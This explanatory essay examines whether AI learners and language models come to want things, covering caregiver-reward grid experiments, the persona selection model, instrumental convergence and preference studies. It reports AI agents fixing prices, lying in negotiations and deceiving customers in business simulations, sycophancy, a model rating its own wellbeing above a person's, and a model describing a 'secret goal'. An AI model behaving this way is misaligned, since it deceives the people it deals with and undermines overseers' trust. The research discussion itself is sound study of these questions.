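After its caregiver left, this learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. Each visit still gave it an internal reward of about 0.4, so the prediction error stayed close to zero and the square kept its learned value. The plain learner got no reward from visits after the caregiver left, so the square lost its value, as a chimpanzee's token would if the machine stopped giving grapes.

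The internal model also helped in new surroundings. The researchers trained learners on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and let them practise on grids with five, guided only by the internal model. The researchers then calculated how much reward the caregiver would have given if she had been watching. The learners scored significantly higher than copies that had stopped learning when she left. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of learners that still received her rewards, though with only ten runs of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner think the internal model transfers well because recognising that a step onto the green square is good is easier than finding a whole route there, which the policy has to do.

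By the definition used here, the learner has acquired a want, because it steers towards the green square, gets round new obstacles, and carries on after the praise that gave the square its value has ended. Because the learner is still learning, this is a stricter test than watching a robot with frozen values collect tokens. The internal model also supplies a continuing reward, of the kind that could keep a miser from spending his banknotes.

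The want lasts, however, because the designers made the internal model learn only from the rewards the caregiver gave while she was there, so her absence does not count as evidence that she has stopped caring about green squares. If the model had kept learning from the zero rewards after she left, it would presumably have come to predict zero, and the behaviour would have faded. A child may well know the difference between a parent who is out and one who has changed her mind, but this learner relies only on P to determine which reward to use. The experiment also did not include a caregiver who came back and disapproved of green squares, so it did not test how easily new reactions could replace the old want.

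### When praise teaches the wrong thing

The learner pursues whatever its internal model rates highly, and the model can be wrong. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained some internal models on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, these learners' internal reward rose while they reached fewer green squares. Some moved in loops that the model mistakenly scored as good. These learners had acquired a goal from praise that differed from the caregiver's.

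In the main experiments, each doubling of the number of rewards cut the model's error about tenfold. If that relation held throughout, a twelfth of the data would make the error several thousand times larger, so perhaps the failure is unsurprising. The researchers conclude from this relation that, in childhood, a learner is ready to leave its caregiver when the drawbacks of a little more feedback outweigh the benefit. More time with the caregiver makes the learner's model more accurate, but care uses resources and delays independence.

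They also tested whether a learner could internalise concern for another agent. In a grid, a boulder blocked a green agent's only path to a green square it was trying to reach. A red agent could move the boulder, but the caregiver rewarded it only when the green agent reached the square. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the plain learner stopped helping, while the one with an internal model kept clearing the path in grids it had not seen before.

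A parent might naturally praise the red agent as soon as it moved the boulder, since its part was then over. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a learner of this kind would then treat moving boulders as the goal, not as a way of helping. It would have come to want for its own sake something the caregiver valued only as a means. An experimenter could detect this by checking whether it moved a boulder that was in nobody's way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a better learner would work out which actions a caregiver approves of for their own sake and which for what they lead to. That learner would again have to infer wants from behaviour.

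Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume from the start that the learners are "socially motivated", and they add the caregiver's reward to the learner's total, along with the penalty for moving. The caregiver exists in the grid only as the numbers she hands out, so a machine that dispensed points for reaching green squares would have had the same effect. The experiment therefore shows how approval could give a learner that already values it a lasting want for something else, but not how a machine could come to value approval or recognise a smile as approval in the first place. Byrnes assigns that part of the problem to an innate circuit.

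A later Google DeepMind paper, *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), also builds the social motive into its agents. The agents perform a simple simulated task called perceptual crossing, in which two participants who can sense each other only by touch have to find one another. Agents rewarded only for curiosity did not come to prefer social interaction. Agents did prefer it when they were also rewarded for imitating the other, influencing it and being influenced by it, and anticipating what it would do. With these rewards, they could cooperate even when only one of them got any outside reward for what the other did.

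The artificial fish, rewarded only by curiosity, came to prefer familiar companions, but their plain cups held nothing else as hard to predict as those companions. Curiosity may lead a machine to seek company only when company is the most surprising thing around. A machine among people would have many other things to be curious about, so its designers could not count on curiosity to make it care what those people thought of it.

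## What does training on human text do to a language model's wants?

A language model doesn't need to be curious about people to learn about them, because people wrote most of the text it has to predict. Written out, the training loss that pretraining reduces is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the word or piece of a word at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after receiving everything before it. The logarithm is natural, and Σ sums over every position in the text. A position adds almost nothing to the loss when p is near 1, and adds more and more as p falls toward 0.

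### What Maria does next

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Maria wanted the promotion, so when her manager asked who could work on Saturday, she raised her hand." No model could be confident of the word "promotion", since Maria could have wanted many things. Knowing that managers need volunteers at weekends helps a model predict "Saturday". To predict "raised", it helps to know what Maria wants. A model that has learned only how staff usually respond to such requests might give the word a probability of 0.1, because many of them don't volunteer. A model that also considers what she wants, and what managers think of volunteers, might give it 0.5. The word then adds 0.69 to the loss instead of 2.30.

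Pretraining therefore favours a representation of Maria's aim, which is a pattern of numbers that the model computes from the opening words and uses in later predictions. If the sentence had begun "Maria dreaded the promotion", the model should compute a different pattern that makes "raised" less likely. Representing her aim also helps the model predict later text in which she praises her manager's dull speech or is cold to a rival. Representing the writer can help too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring them can make that speaker's text easier to predict.

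The training loss doesn't strictly require a model to track what characters want and know. A model could lower the loss a little by learning that "raised her hand" often comes soon after "asked who could". Such shortcuts work less well on unusual stories. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example partly written by the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job as vice-president. He has been quietly pursuing the same job, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. A stock of common phrases seems unlikely to produce that ending, which makes sense only given what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

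Prediction turns into behaviour when a program uses the model to write. The program picks the next piece of text according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the existing text, and repeats. Suppose the text is Maria's correspondence, and developers have connected the program to a real email account. Her manager turns her down for a promotion. People who want a promotion usually try again, so the next email will probably ask what she would need to achieve by spring. The system is now steering towards a promotion and adapting to an obstacle, although nobody rewarded it for promotions. If Maria had wanted only the extra pay, and her manager explained that a promotion wouldn't bring any, the next email would probably drop the matter. The system would then pass the devaluation test by responding as the character would.

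A want is a lasting disposition, but the want a language model expresses when it continues a text lasts only as long as the text that prompted it. A model that writes in the voice of someone who wants company will, given a different opening, just as readily write in the voice of someone who wants to be left alone.

### Imitating without wanting to

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes pretraining as a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". If the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context, so learning what comes next and learning what to do are the same thing. They are different in a person. A boy watching a skateboarder learns to predict sights and sounds, but to skateboard himself he has to send commands to his own muscles, and there is no straightforward way to translate those predictions into muscle commands.

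Byrnes concludes that people imitate others because they want to, whether or not they realise it, and that this wanting always comes from reward. A pretrained model imitates human text without wanting to, but he thinks it picks up human-like desires anyway, because they underlie the behaviour it learns to produce. This makes pretraining an exception to his claim that a machine can watch people pursue things without coming to want those things.

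One reader objected that infants learn a lot without choosing to. They learn that objects still exist when they can't see them, and they pick up a language along with its assumptions about who causes what. They don't seem to learn these things in response to reward. If children learn kindness in the same way, from adults who take it for granted, then people may sometimes acquire social motives much as a language model does.

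Byrnes doubted the example, since nobody has raised a child among adults who thought hidden objects vanish. He also cited a study in which chicks behaved as though hidden objects persisted, even though they had never met another animal. He mainly replied that learning a fact is different from imitating someone. People in every culture know they could be cruel or dishonest, so they can't be kind merely because no alternative has occurred to them. They choose to be kind, and the choice depends on what they want. The reader accepted that human motives have a different source from a language model's, but still thought culture might help shape the social drives themselves.

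Another reader argued that people sometimes do what they predict, even when they don't want to. Frightened drivers steer into the obstacle they are staring at, and police officers have shot suspects who had already surrendered, apparently because they had pictured having to shoot. Similarly, a man who stops thinking of himself as lazy may start to work harder. These cases suggest that Byrnes separates prediction from desire too sharply. But they don't show that people usually acquire wants this way, and the driver plainly doesn't want to hit the obstacle. Byrnes answered that even if the brain contains something like a language model, safety depends on how the whole system works.

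### How much comes from pretraining?

Byrnes thinks that when a current language model does something skilful, "99%" of the explanation is that humans would output the same thing in similar circumstances, and post-training accounts for the rest. He supports the figure with a "somewhat-made-up example" of a model asked for a difficult mathematical proof. Before training, the chance of a correct answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰. Pretraining raises it to 0.1 per cent, training on people's or other models' ratings to 1 per cent, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent.

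In that case, pretraining has multiplied the chance by 10⁴⁷ and post-training by 300. Counted in factors of ten, pretraining contributed 47 out of about 49.5, or 95 per cent. The numbers are guesses, so the difference from 99 per cent hardly matters. The method of counting matters more. An untrained model produces gibberish, so the method credits pretraining with spelling and grammar as well as mathematics. Suppose a model expressed a want in one in a thousand conversations before post-training and in a third of them afterwards. The same method could credit pretraining with 95 per cent of that want, because pretraining supplied nearly everything needed to express it, even though post-training made the want typical of the model.

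Byrnes suggests thinking of post-training as favouring some of the patterns learned in pretraining over others. He cautions that much of the training text is fiction, that models don't always generalise as people would, and that his rule may fail if developers greatly expand training on checkable tasks.

### A character with nobody behind it

If a system writes emails on behalf of Maria, a fictional character who wants a promotion, it isn't obvious that the system wants the promotion too. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot's behaviour as "role-play all the way down". They distinguish the simulator, which is the pretrained model together with the program that draws text from it, from the characters it simulates. In their account, a character can appear to have goals to the extent that the simulation is convincing, but the simulator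 has no goals of its own that it plays these characters to achieve.

"Role Play with Large Language Models" compares a language model to a player in a game of twenty questions who never picks an object but gives answers consistent with the earlier ones. When a model plays this game and the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits its answers. If asked to generate that reply again, it sometimes names a different object. The model likewise keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on, unlike an actor who has studied a part.

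A similar check could count against this view. Researchers could cut off many stories before they reveal what the character wants, then have a pretrained model continue each one many times. If the model had no goals, the characters' wants should vary about as widely as they do in similar human writing. If characters of all kinds kept pursuing the same outcome, and the stories gave no reason to expect it, the model itself would seem to have a preference.

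Marks and colleagues ran an experiment along these lines, although they designed it to study a different theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that offered it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than reply as the assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it gave a substantially higher probability to whichever result led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model that Anthropic had made Claude Sonnet 4.5 from usually gave each result about 50 per cent.

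So the pretrained model behaved as Shanahan and colleagues would expect, but after post-training, a preference affected the text even when the assistant wasn't speaking. Their account of pretrained models may therefore not carry over to the assistants people use. This doesn't refute their paper, which is about pretrained models and allows that further training may blur the line between simulator and character.

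### A character that stays

Under the persona selection model proposed by Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Users of an AI system are mostly talking to this character, and its traits largely explain what the system does. In *persona selection model*, a short summary of the idea, Anthropic writes that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

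The main reason for denying that Maria's emails express a want is that she disappears when the text ends. That reason would not apply to the Assistant, which appears in every conversation. If the Assistant has a stable disposition to pursue some outcome, that disposition lasts as long as the trained parameters do. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to count minds in language models, similarly distinguishes the many fleeting characters a model can play from those, such as the assistant, that have a stable profile researchers can identify again.

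The content of the Assistant's goals might also come from the training text. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including words about not revealing its "secret goal", and the model continued by describing a goal of making paperclips. Writers have long used an AI that makes endless paperclips to illustrate dangerous goals, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal in training, so the model apparently drew on stories about AI. But because the researchers had supplied the idea that a secret goal existed, the result is better evidence of where the model finds material for such a goal than of whether it had one.

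Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their theory. They discuss several apparent cases, such as a model claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and attribute them to limited ability, as when a novelist gives a scientist a mistaken line. That is plausible for arithmetic, but a good deal of strange behaviour could be explained away like this. A clearer test would be whether the system steers towards something that none of its characters wants. They describe how this could happen. Suppose developers train a system to keep users talking. It might learn to become whichever character holds a particular user's attention, such as a cheerful friend for one user and a stern coach for another. The system as a whole would then be pursuing attention, even though neither character would care about it for its own sake.

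Another result may conflict with the theory in a different way. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that an assistant became less likely to choose spreadsheet work after training on stories about people whose body language suggested they disliked it. The stories contained no AI characters, so it is not obvious why they changed the Assistant's preferences. Perhaps the model treats the Assistant as one of a family of similar characters. In related experiments, the Assistant picked up habits more often from helpful characters like itself than from dismissive ones.

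Whether the theory remains useful also depends on how developers train their models. Neural networks that start from random parameters can learn to win at chess through reinforcement learning alone, without any human character to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give language models more opportunity to develop goals this way. They say that post-training grew substantially during 2025 but that they did not have the impression that their theory had become less useful, which they describe as an intuition, not a measurement.

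### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Soares think we shouldn't expect a system that predicts people to be like those people. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She has to know how drunk Alice differs from drunk Carol, and her predictions would be worse if she were drunk herself. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would tend to keep her sober. She could also act out what she expects Alice to do next without getting drunk.

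People often predict how others will feel or act by imagining themselves in the same situation. This works because human brains are alike, so one person's anger is a fair guide to another's. A language model starts out with nothing like a human brain, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it will find other ways to predict anger. They therefore doubt that training a model only on the kindest things people have written would make it kind. They think it would imitate kindness, and we would not know what was producing the behavior.

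Drunkenness and anger are useful examples for asking what a model feels, but less useful for asking what it wants, because a want here requires only a disposition to steer. Suppose pretraining gave a model a fixed desire for promotion that affected everything it wrote. The model would then predict the writing of contented gardeners badly, and training would weaken the desire. This part of the argument seems sound, and it explains why a pretrained model should not have one person's wants all the time. But a desire that affected the text only when the model was predicting Maria's writing would improve its predictions. After post-training, the system mostly has to produce one character, so a want that suits this character no longer hurts its performance much.

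Byrnes objects, on different grounds, that Yudkowsky is picturing human prediction and has missed how strange pretraining is. The actress forms an expectation and then decides what to do about it, according to what she wants. In a pretrained model, the prediction is already the output, with no later step where anyone decides whether to perform it. If so, the model may contain nothing that corresponds to the actress.

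Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that post-training might add the missing step. Their view would be weakened if researchers could trace a model's choices in unfamiliar situations to the aims of the character it presents, and found no other process that could overrule those aims. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to play the character convincingly, so more observations of good behaviour won't settle the matter.

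### Looking for the character's aims

While a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in them that tends to appear when the text involves, say, flattery. They can then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model is writing. If this makes its output more or less flattering, the pattern helps cause the behaviour rather than just accompanying it.

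Marks and colleagues summarise several studies of this kind. Wang and colleagues (2025) examined versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that had started to behave badly in general after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. One pattern in the model's internal activity controlled this change more than any other, and the researchers could increase or suppress the bad behaviour by altering it. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. Chen and colleagues (2025) found patterns for "evil", for flattery and for a tendency to make things up. Each pattern produced the corresponding behaviour, and both instructions and training could shift the patterns.

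Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. Pushing the activations along it, away from the Assistant, seemed to make the model stop identifying as an AI. The direction already existed before post-training, when it appeared to represent helpful, professional people. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect emotions as accurately in the activations of pretrained models as in those of models trained to follow instructions.

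These results support the claim that post-training largely reuses what pretraining learned about people. They also make it harder to think of the Assistant as a thin mask, because the patterns that represent bad characters in books help make the Assistant behave badly. But an actress playing a drunk also draws on what she knows about drunks, so shared patterns don't prove that nothing is behind the performance. Marks and colleagues add that the patterns carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, in which case researchers would tend to miss new ones.

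Most of these patterns also represent traits rather than wants. A flatterer may want a promotion, or he may just be in the habit of agreeing with people. To test whether a character's goal guides the model, researchers could find the pattern that represents Maria's desire for promotion and replace it with one for a quiet life. They would leave the text of the story unchanged, including her manager's refusal of her first request. If the goal does guide the model, the model should then have Maria look for ways to avoid extra work instead of another route to the promotion.

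### Thousands of earlier applicants

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that treating large models mainly as agents is a mistake. It compares them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others have learned. A market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model sums up a vast amount of writing in a form that people can rearrange. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. On this view, the ambition in the letter belongs to those applicants and to the person applying. The chatbot seems to have aims, as Peter Rabbit does, because stories about agents are a good way to pass on information. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi) takes the same position, calling it a "category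 error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

The comparison with a library catalogue explains well where the material for a language model's apparent wants comes from, but it doesn't rule out that the model has wants. Unlike a catalogue, a model can send a second email after the first one fails. Farrell and colleagues would expect a real agent to perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them in light of evidence, and design novel goals. In 2025 they thought all artificial systems were very far from these human capacities, but they saw no reason in principle why one could not acquire them.

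Their list makes the view testable. The strongest evidence against it would be a language model that formed a goal that didn't come from its users, developers or training text, and then pursued that goal as circumstances changed. Models now do some of the other things on the list. Marks and colleagues mention coding assistants that search through a program for information they need to finish a task. They also describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business and was told to maximise profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. A catalogue couldn't have done that, but the goal of making money came from the people who set up the simulation.

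## Do today's models want money or status, or only use them?

If a model told to maximise profit fixes prices, it may only be following the instruction, in which case it should stop pursuing profit when the task ends. But it might also have learned from people's writing or ratings to want money for its own sake, and would then pursue money it had no use for. Or it might want something else and pursue money as a means to it, as any competent planner would. The same three explanations apply to an AI that seeks praise or a high rank.

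The explanations can overlap. An assistant that obeys a user's request to win a chess tournament may come to want money for the entry fee as a means to that end.

### Why a chess robot would want money

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because any sufficiently advanced system will have certain "drives" unless it is carefully designed to avoid them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that cares only about chess. He assumes it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. More time, matter and energy would help with almost any goal, so the robot will try to get them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds money, which the robot could spend on chess books and tutors.

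Suppose the robot has one day left before a tournament. If it practises alone, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning. If it spends the morning earning money to pay a tutor and the afternoon practising with the tutor, its chance is 40 per cent. It will therefore earn the money, although money isn't part of its goal. If the tutor offered to work for nothing, the robot would have no reason to earn anything.

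Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the "instrumental convergence thesis". Under this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, because these help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because people can have good reasons to do something, such as file a tax return, without having a drive to do it. He also argues that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check its count again and again, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

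The thesis applies less well to current models. Bostrom is mainly discussing superintelligent agents, and he says that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice instrumental reasons. An agent that can't easily turn resources into something useful may not find them worth acquiring. For example, a bank account wouldn't help a chatbot correct the spelling in a letter.

Bostrom thinks that people accumulate much of their wealth for social reasons, including status, whereas an artificial mind need not care about its reputation for its own sake. It might still need a good reputation, because it will miss profitable deals if potential partners don't trust it to keep its side of a bargain. For this instrumental reason, it might deliberately give itself a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify that it has that goal.

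### Turning choices into utilities

Instrumental convergence is a claim about how agents with goals will behave, so researchers first need to know whether a model has consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving $500,000, receiving a kayak, becoming chief technology officer of Google and becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. The researchers repeated most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options.

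They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that express how much a model prefers each outcome, that would reproduce its answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they let each utility vary along a bell curve:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

Here μx and μy (mu) are the average utilities of the two outcomes, and σx² and σy² (sigma) are their variances, which measure how much the utilities fluctuate. Φ (phi) gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number, so Φ(0) is one half.

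Suppose the $500,000 has an average utility of 1.5, the kayak has 0.5, and both variances are 0.5. The number in the outer brackets is then (1.5 − 0.5)/√1 = 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose the money 84 times in 100. If both variances were 2, the number would fall to 0.5 and the model would choose the money 69 times in 100. Mazeika and colleagues started with the model's choices, used a computer to adjust the averages and variances until the formula matched those choices, and checked the result against choices they had left out of the fitting.

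A single set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models showed circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, in fewer than one in a hundred of the sampled sets of three options. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

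Mazeika and colleagues also tested for instrumental preferences with 20 small scenarios in which one situation makes a good result more likely than another does. As models got larger, their utilities for the earlier situations more closely matched what those situations usually lead to. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work reducing the chance of promotion. They conclude that the models value some things as means to others. But a model could give the same answers by repeating the preferences of people, who value hard work because it can lead to promotion.

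### What the utilities say about money and self-regard

Money played a larger part in a test of patience, in which Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum one to sixty months later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum n months away keeps 1/(1 + kn) of its value. If k is 0.1, for example, money is worth half as much after ten months and a seventh as much after sixty. With a fixed discount factor γ, money would instead lose the same percentage of its value every month. If its value also halved in ten months, less than a fiftieth would be left after sixty.

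People also tend to discount money hyperbolically. GPT-4o had no use for the $1,000 in either case, so human writing about money probably shaped its answers a good deal. Some models have also picked up our suspicion of free offers. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) studied how much money models would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience. They sometimes turned down money even when no waiting was required and called the offer suspicious, which the paper compares with how people respond. These are human-like opinions about money, but nobody tested whether the models would make an effort to get any.

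In their most widely discussed results, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. They did this by comparing the utilities of different amounts of wellbeing for different individuals. They also scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, though power is not the same as status. Models of all sizes moderately favoured non-coercive power, while larger models disfavoured coercive power.

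### How much depends on the question

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges a related result, in which GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others. The paper tested the model on the same countries using two scales. A four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one side, produced much the same ranking as before. When a five-point scale let the model answer that the lives were equally valuable, the scores became more uniform. The self-regard result also comes from forced choices, so it may be open to the same objection.

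Mazeika and colleagues had already considered part of this problem. They noticed that models sometimes picked "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and they interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference. When they averaged over both orders of the options, such answers became a 50–50 split, and the resulting utilities predicted other choices better. GPT-4o's rankings also stayed much the same across seven languages and when the punctuation or option labels changed. But all these variations still forced the model to choose, so the objection about a missing middle option remains.

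Newer models differ in how much they are affected by the way a choice is presented. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They looked for the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble to the safe option. Reversing the order of the options moved Claude Opus 5's switching point by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. Neither change affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

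Those three models may have been consistent because they calculated the average payoff, which doesn't change with the wording of the question. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly do this. GPT-5.6 Sol was less consistent when the prizes were dollars. It valued a gamble at its average payoff when that was $10, but when it was $10 million, the model would accept about 8 per cent less to avoid the risk. Opus 5 would accept about 15 per cent less, so it would take a sure $8.5 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. People also become more cautious as the stakes rise. The researchers think the models may have learned this from human text, or that post-training may have made them careful about important decisions.

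Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found something similar when twelve models chose between investments. The models ranked the investments consistently, and all of them were risk-averse. But moving an investment to a different place on the list, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could change the strength of a model's preference. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that inconsistent choices may come from several rankings within one model, as we might expect of a system that can play many characters.

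### Does flattery show a want for approval?

Language models often give the answers people want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Training on ratings can produce it even if raters only slightly prefer flattery. Suppose a user shows a model a weak poem. One reply praises the poem and another points out its faults, and raters choose the praise 60 per cent of the time. Developers often use such comparisons to train a second network, called a reward model, to score replies. The gap between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, here log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

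The developers then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

new odds = old odds × exp(gap/λ)

where λ (lambda) sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If praise and criticism were equally likely at first and λ is 0.1, the model will now praise the poem about 98 per cent of the time. Training has turned a mild preference among raters into an almost invariable habit, and the calculation doesn't require the model to want anything.

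People notice flattery in current models. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to give to charity and then discussed the decision with either a language model or a human adviser. Participants found the model's advice more sycophantic than the human advisers', meaning it agreed more with their first opinion and reassured them more about it. The difference was fairly large, at 0.63 standard deviations. But this was the participants' impression, and the study didn't compare models before and after training on ratings. The models were also more likely than the human advisers to mention their own donation preferences, which a pure flatterer might avoid.

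To tell whether a model wants approval or just has a flattering style, researchers would have to check whether it stops flattering people when criticism would win more approval. Suppose a poet shows a model her poem and says she will be grateful next month to anyone who warns her of a weak line today. A model that wants her approval should criticise the poem, while one with a fixed style would keep praising it. But a model that wants to help her would criticise it too. Researchers therefore also need a case where helping her conflicts with pleasing her, such as a choice between correcting an error she will never notice and polishing a sentence she is sure to praise.

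They could then tell the model that she will never read its reply. If it wanted her approval, it would have no reason to keep polishing the sentence, unless it found imagined approval rewarding, as Byrnes thinks people do. If it polished the sentence anyway, a learned style would be the simpler explanation. The donation study didn't include such a test, and a learned style is enough to explain its results.

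### Offering to pay

A model that wanted money might work harder for it. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts promised money for each correct answer, but this had no detectable effect on accuracy.

It's not clear how much this shows. The models got every addition problem right without being promised anything, so money couldn't have improved those scores. They may also have been close to their limit on harder tasks such as Sudoku, where they averaged 25 per cent. And they had no way of receiving the money, so a model that wanted money but realised it wouldn't be paid would have performed the same as one that didn't want money.

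Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used tasks on which the models had room to improve. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues had done. These utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

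Entries written for a high-ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt urged the model to make an effort, its entry beat one written without that urging 76.8 per cent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved its entries. Entries written for a harmful cause were worse than entries with no cause attached, so the models did take the sponsor into account. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid.

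So a model can rank outcomes consistently without working any harder for the ones it ranks highest. This weakens the case for calling its utilities wants, since a want has to steer behaviour. But Zhou and Ackerman offered neither money nor status, so their result is only indirect evidence about whether models want them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a gap between models' stated preferences and their behaviour that does involve money. The paper uses models' answers to preference questions to predict what would happen in the last round of several games, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

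*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested coins against something two Claude models seemed to like. When the models could read letters on various themes, Opus 4 chose one theme 42 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4 chose it 55 per cent. When the researchers added coin costs and rewards, the models still chose it about a quarter of the time. Coins apparently had some influence, but the researchers weren't sure what the coins meant to the models. A model that has read a lot about games may collect coins because games usually reward players for doing so.

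### Agents in business

Business simulations let agents pursue money over a long period, but the designers usually tell them to. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studies Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents, typically four, run rival vending machines for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and is scored on its profit. The instructions tell the agents to run their businesses profitably and don't mention honesty or collusion. *CoffeeBench* (2026) lists colluding on prices and misleading suppliers among the misconduct researchers have reported in similar simulations.

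If an agent itself strongly wanted profit, it should be hard to talk out of pursuing it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) compares pricing agents told to maximise a user's profit with agents also told to avoid collusion. With the added instruction, the average price fell from $1.55 to $1.47, and a measure of extra profit fell from 0.20 to zero. An agent determined to make money might have looked for a less obvious way to keep prices high. Obedience explains the change more easily, although an agent that only weakly wanted profit could also have followed the new instruction.

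There is less evidence on reputation. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), language models acted as sellers in a simulated online market. In one version, customers' ratings had no effect on sales or prices, so a seller that cared only about profit should have deceived its customers every time. The sellers did not always do so. They may have cared about their ratings, but they may also have learned to be honest in post-training, or assumed that ratings affect sales, as they do in real shops. Researchers could separate honesty from the other two explanations by removing the ratings. Honest sellers would behave as before, while sellers that cared about ratings for any reason would deceive more.

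Even a seller that valued its ratings might want only to be trusted. A test of whether agents want status would have to let them gain admiration or outrank others only by doing their assigned work less well.

### Money that buys nothing

In the first part of an experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues, nine models chose between gambles and sure amounts of tokens that bought nothing. In the second part, the prompt said the tokens would bring the model or another AI extra computer processors, make its answers more helpful, or bring a person $10 each. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences, nearly always by becoming more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol treated worthless and useful tokens alike.

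This doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol wanted tokens for their own sake, because its instructions were to play a game in which there was nothing else to choose. And the experiment measured how cautious the models were, not how much they wanted the prize.

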